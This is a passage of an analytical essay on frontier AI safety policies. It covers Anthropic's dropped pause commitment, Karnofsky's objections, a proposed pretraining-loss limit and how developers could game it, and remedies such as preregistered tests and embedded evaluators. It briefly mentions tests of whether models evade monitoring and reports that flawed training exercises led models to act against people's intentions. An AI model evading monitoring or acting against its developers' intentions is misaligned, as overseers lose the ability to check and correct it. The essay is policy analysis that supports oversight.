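People also rely on safety commitments when making decisions. After version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy came out, one critic recalled that the company's employees had almost always contrasted the policy with vaguer promises and had said that outsiders should hold the company to it. Anyone who had taken a job at Anthropic or argued against stricter laws because of the promise to pause could not easily undo that decision when the company dropped the promise.

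### Karnofsky's case against

Karnofsky helped METR develop the if-then design in 2023. He has worked full time at Anthropic since January 2025 and began arguing for the change a month later. He gives his own views, not the company's, but the change gave his employer more freedom, so there is reason to read his account with some caution. But he also saw from the inside how the promises affected decisions, which few of his critics could do.

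He hoped the design would push companies to finish their safeguards in time, test practices that governments could later require, and build agreement about the dangers. By his account, it was never meant to make one company stop on its own.

Karnofsky thinks a public standard worked well for Anthropic's filters against questions about weapons. Making a model resist users' tricks takes work from many departments with other priorities, because someone has to run the filters cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless questions are blocked, and decide who gets an exemption. The standard made it clear to all these people that the work mattered. The goal was hard to reach but possible, and Karnofsky compares it to a runner's personal best, which motivates the runner more than a world record would.

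Nobody at Anthropic could treat the next level of safeguards that way. People generally understood the old policy to mean that the company would have to protect its most capable models from theft by governments. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of building such models within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the security ready by then unless Anthropic paused, perhaps for years. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security a little at a time and hope the requirement would not apply soon. He noticed that they no longer worked with the urgency they had before.

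Karnofsky also believes that criteria written early can misdirect effort. Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights, which he had himself emphasised, and may have neglected duller improvements that would protect it against many kinds of attack. Employees disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled engineers with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it excluded that threat, and he suspects the company would have met this narrower standard without one of its main new controls. He expects people who find a rule unreasonable to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it.

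His most serious complaint is about measurement. If Anthropic had declared a model over one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to slow down or stop, and he expected the public to gain little from the delay. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models fell short or that the safeguards were on schedule, though he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

GovAI's reviewers saw the same danger but regretted losing the signal a pause would have sent. Karnofsky doubts that anyone would have listened. He expects a long period in which companies can prove neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. He thinks a company that paused during that period would look alarmist, and some of its rivals would see an opportunity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) worried instead that the system for deciding on releases had broken down.

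Most of Karnofsky's examples concern what Anthropic had to do after a model crossed a threshold. They give good reason to doubt that the company chose the right safeguards in 2023, but much less reason not to state in advance which test it will run or what score will count as crossing the threshold.

Karnofsky's preference for achievable goals also has a drawback. A company that chooses goals because it expects to meet them may get a lot of useful work done, but it will never learn from missing a goal that it ought to stop. Karnofsky accepts that a pause by one company could be right in some circumstances, and he has a private document describing them. He does not want Anthropic to commit to pausing in those circumstances because he doubts he can define them well enough. He could still leave a sealed copy of the document with an outside body. It would bind nobody, but people could check later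 whether those circumstances had arisen and what the company had done.

### Which rules produce more motivated reasoning

A simple model helps to compare the two worries. Let p be the probability, in the opinion of a company's staff, that a model has crossed a threshold. Let C be the cost to the company of declaring this, in safeguards, delay and lost sales. Let D be the cost to the company if it says nothing and the model turns out to have crossed, through fines, lawsuits and lost trust. A company that considered only its own costs would make the declaration if

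p × D > C, or equivalently p > C / D

Suppose D is 100. If the declaration means adding filters that cost 10, the company will declare once the probability passes 10%. If it means a pause that costs 80, the company will wait until the probability passes 80%. Real employees also care about other things, but they would have the same incentive.

Karnofsky objects that a severe automatic consequence gives a company more to lose by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Advocates of fixed criteria are mainly concerned with enforcement, because outsiders can more easily catch a company that breaks a precise, published rule. Both can be right. The worst combination is a vague threshold with a severe consequence, because the company then has much to lose by declaring and can easily defend staying silent. Anthropic's old thresholds for its most capable models were close to this.

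The few known cases fit Karnofsky's view that companies are more candid when candour requires less of them fairly well. Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it had crossed the weapons threshold when the filters it needed to comply were nearly finished, and it declared its research threshold met after it had removed the automatic pause. But the models had also become much more capable by then, which may fully explain both decisions.

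In scientific publishing, registered reports, which journals agree to publish whatever the results, contain far fewer successful predictions than ordinary papers. Preregistration alone has shown no clear drop. Differences between the researchers or the counting methods may explain part of this, but it suggests that fixing the plan does more good when the researcher's stake in the result is also reduced. A safety policy can reduce a developer's stake only in part, because the developer will always have some interest in whether it can sell its model.

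A company still has a motive to release its model when the consequence of crossing a threshold is milder, but the motive affects a different step. Under the old policy, a company that wanted to proceed had to find that its model was below the threshold, whereas under the new one it can admit that the model is above the threshold and argue that release is justified anyway. This is probably better for outsiders, who can criticise a published argument more easily than a private choice of prompts, but it helps the public only if somebody can act on the criticism. Discretion also gives the company new ways to justify release, such as estimating risk in words it has never defined.

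### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a measurement that developers usually keep secret and proposed using it to set limits. The measurement is pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. It records how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the loss is its average surprise at each token:

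loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(token i, given the tokens before it), summed over all N tokens

A loss of 0.7 means the model predicts the next token about as well as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. A lower loss means better predictions.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki's proposal. Pachocki expected further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. He wanted developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

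Loss is an attractive basis for pacing AI development because developers can measure it easily on every model and forecast it before training ends. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considered loss a much better basis than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers.

Anthropic's chief science officer responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own curve, but argued that loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for good results. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used.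 The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz noticed a similar pattern in OpenAI's graph, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were close together despite being released almost three years apart. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 had come from later stages of training.

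The second drawback Kaplan raises is that developers could game the limit. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, he argued that a company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, and lose almost nothing by doing so. A developer might, for instance, move some of its best material from the first stage of training to the second, and measure the loss before the model had learned from it.

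A developer can also change a model's loss per token by changing how its software divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 680, and the software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens. The loss per token is 680 / 1,000 = 0.68, inside the range that worried Pachocki. If the developer retrains the model with longer tokens, so that the passage contains only 900, and the total loss stays the same, the loss per token rises to 680 / 900, or about 0.76, even though the model predicts the passage exactly as well as before. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a naive comparison of loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit.

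Dividing the total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens would solve that problem. But according to Faisal, Kaplan warns that each company also measures loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the curves but not their heights. A common limit would require a shared set of test texts, which someone would have to keep out of every company's training data.

The third drawback is that a limit on the first stage would give companies a reason to do more of the second, reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to the Chinese report, Anthropic has evidence that flaws in some of its thousands of training exercises contributed to recent incidents. Developers could therefore obey the limit and still make their models more dangerous. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica,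 2026) draws on Kaplan's reply to argue that they could also use the waiting time to look for better training methods.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under such a limit. Among models whose weights anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, two years under the limit would produce about as much progress as one year without it. Ivanov is unsure it would, particularly once companies could improve their models only in the later stages. They would probably put more effort into those stages, so the limit would slow them less.

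These problems don't make the measurement useless. Mowshowitz identified two of them, the missing second stage and the incomparable scores, and still wanted every developer to publish its figures. Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone. Critics found the faults within about two weeks of the proposal, before any company had agreed to a limit. Developers can now change the measure without anyone suspecting them of helping a particular model pass, which is a strong argument for announcing criteria early.

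Kaplan would add a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer would find it harder to quietly lower the capability score, because customers want capable models. The other two measures lack this protection, and Anthropic has already found the speed of research hard to measure.

The rule for combining several measures matters as much as the measures themselves. Suppose a developer has a 50% chance of successfully gaming each of three measures, independently. If the limit applies when any one measure crosses its threshold, the developer must game all three and avoids the limit 12.5% of the time. If the limit applies only when all three have crossed, gaming one is enough, and the developer avoids the limit 87.5% of the time.

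The threshold would be arbitrary however the measure was corrected. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. A developer that stops at 0.7 is taking a precaution without having found out whether the model is dangerous.

### Rules that might answer the objections

A plan can state what the developer will do if a test shows neither danger nor safety. Releasing the model as usual would let the developer gain from a weak test, while pausing would delay release by months after every unclear result, and Karnofsky expects unclear results for a long time. The developer could instead release the model with extra safeguards while running a larger test, as Anthropic's treatment of Opus 4 suggests. The safeguards would have to stay in place until the larger test was finished, so that the developer had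 no reason to delay it.

A default works best when a moderate safeguard exists. Filters can stop a customer from asking about viruses, but they do little about a model that might sabotage its developer's research. For that danger, the default might be closer monitoring and an outside review, which would be less burdensome than a pause but also less protective.

Early criteria will sometimes be wrong, so developers need a way to correct them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a dated changelog. A stricter rule would let developers tighten criteria immediately but loosen them only for models they had not yet begun training. Under that rule, Anthropic could still have narrowed its security standard in May 2025, but Opus 4 would have had to meet the old one.

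Such a rule would have been awkward for the threshold on new kinds of weapon, because many models met the old wording if it was read literally. Anthropic would have had to treat Mythos Preview as over the threshold or publicly waive the rule for that model. A waiver seems acceptable if the company must give its reasons and an outside body must agree, since without outside agreement a company could waive the rule for any model. The rule also needs a clear definition of a new model, because a developer could otherwise resume training an existing model for a day and call the result new.

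Karnofsky argues that people should judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that a looser policy is worse. That is reasonable when they can see the evidence behind the revision, but if the company has seen test results that outsiders have not, the timing of the revision is some of the best evidence outsiders have. Delaying a looser rule would let them concentrate on its merits, because the rule would not apply to the model about to go on sale.

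Another remedy is to have two bodies outside the developer's control, one to set the criterion and the other to judge the result. In the model above, the judge would then not bear the cost C. Karnofsky supports outside review but describes several difficulties. Many Anthropic employees have social ties to the AI safety community and could become large donors to the nonprofit organisations that might review the company. Government agencies may not want to comment publicly on one company's practices. A careless reviewer could do great damage, since the company could not easily defend itself in public without disclosing secrets.

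Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs. This would make it much harder to hide a weak test. But evaluators who can only report can be overruled, as the regulator could overrule the experts who voted against aducanumab. The company would also choose the evaluators and might be able to end their access.

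A resumption criterion answers the worry that a pause could go on indefinitely. If staff know what would end it, they can estimate the consequences of declaring a threshold crossed, and they have a goal to work towards. Pachocki's milestone for monitoring outlines such a criterion. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far AI should exceed people's abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would need safeguards in place before each further step. Neither proposal will restrain anyone until somebody specifies a test of the monitoring or the safeguards and a passing result.

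A resumption criterion that nobody could meet would not satisfy Karnofsky either. A company that had to be secure against the most capable governments might wait for years. An automatic end date would limit the wait but defeat the purpose, because the company could then resume without meeting the criterion. A better compromise would be a fixed date on which the company had to publish its progress and an outside body had to decide whether to keep, change or lift the restriction.

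The last possibility is to fix the test and leave the response to judgment. Before training a model, a developer would register the tasks, the elicitation effort and the score that counts, and it would later publish the result. Its leaders could then decide how to respond, but would have to explain their decision. This would meet most of Karnofsky's objections, since a high score would not automatically trigger a ruinous pause. He recalls that Anthropic's published report on its ASL-3 safeguards had a similar effect, because colleagues who wanted to weaken a safeguard would remember that they'd have to explain the change in the next update.

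Version 3.0 let Anthropic's leaders choose the evidence as well as the response. Anthropic says good tests go out of date too quickly to write into a policy. That is a fair objection to naming a test in 2023 for a model built in 2026, but a developer could still register a new test for each model. In 2024 Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart proposed that regulators require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, for instance that the tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger and that testers have drawn out the model's full ability. If a developer lists these assumptions beforehand and later wants to disregard a bad result, it will have to say which of them turned out to be false.

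A developer that fixes only the test in advance can publish an alarming result and still release the model. Whether that is tolerable depends on who can stop the release.

### Where the two sides differ

If governments wanted to make AI safe, Karnofsky would recommend something like drug approval, in which every developer must show that the risk is low before it can proceed. He objects to one company accepting that burden while its rivals do not. Much of the dispute is therefore about what happens when a single company stops. He expects less careful developers to take its place, while GovAI's reviewers think that a pause could also have alerted governments and the public.

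In late November 2026, as Faisal reports, Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for its next model by six weeks, citing concern about AI systems improving themselves. No fixed threshold required the delay, so a company with discretion can sometimes choose to slow down. But six weeks is short, and nobody yet knows whether any rival will respond by delaying too.

The two sides also have different kinds of companies in mind. Karnofsky thinks these policies work mostly through employees who take them seriously, and that no one knows enough to write rules that would make an indifferent company safe. He hopes companies will compete on the quality of their published risk reports. Advocates of binding criteria want protection against an indifferent company, or against a careful one whose leaders or finances change. The more someone trusts a developer's staff, the more they will worry about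 rules that force the staff into a mistake rather than about exceptions the staff could make.

Karnofsky and some critics also disagree about when Anthropic should have given up its promise to pause. Karnofsky wanted the company to do so before it had a model dangerous enough to require a pause, because he thought that abandoning the promise at the last moment would encourage other companies to abandon theirs. Some critics would have preferred that Anthropic keep the promise until it had to invoke an exception, and then say publicly that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky expects that such an announcement, made on unclear evidence, would have alarmed nobody.
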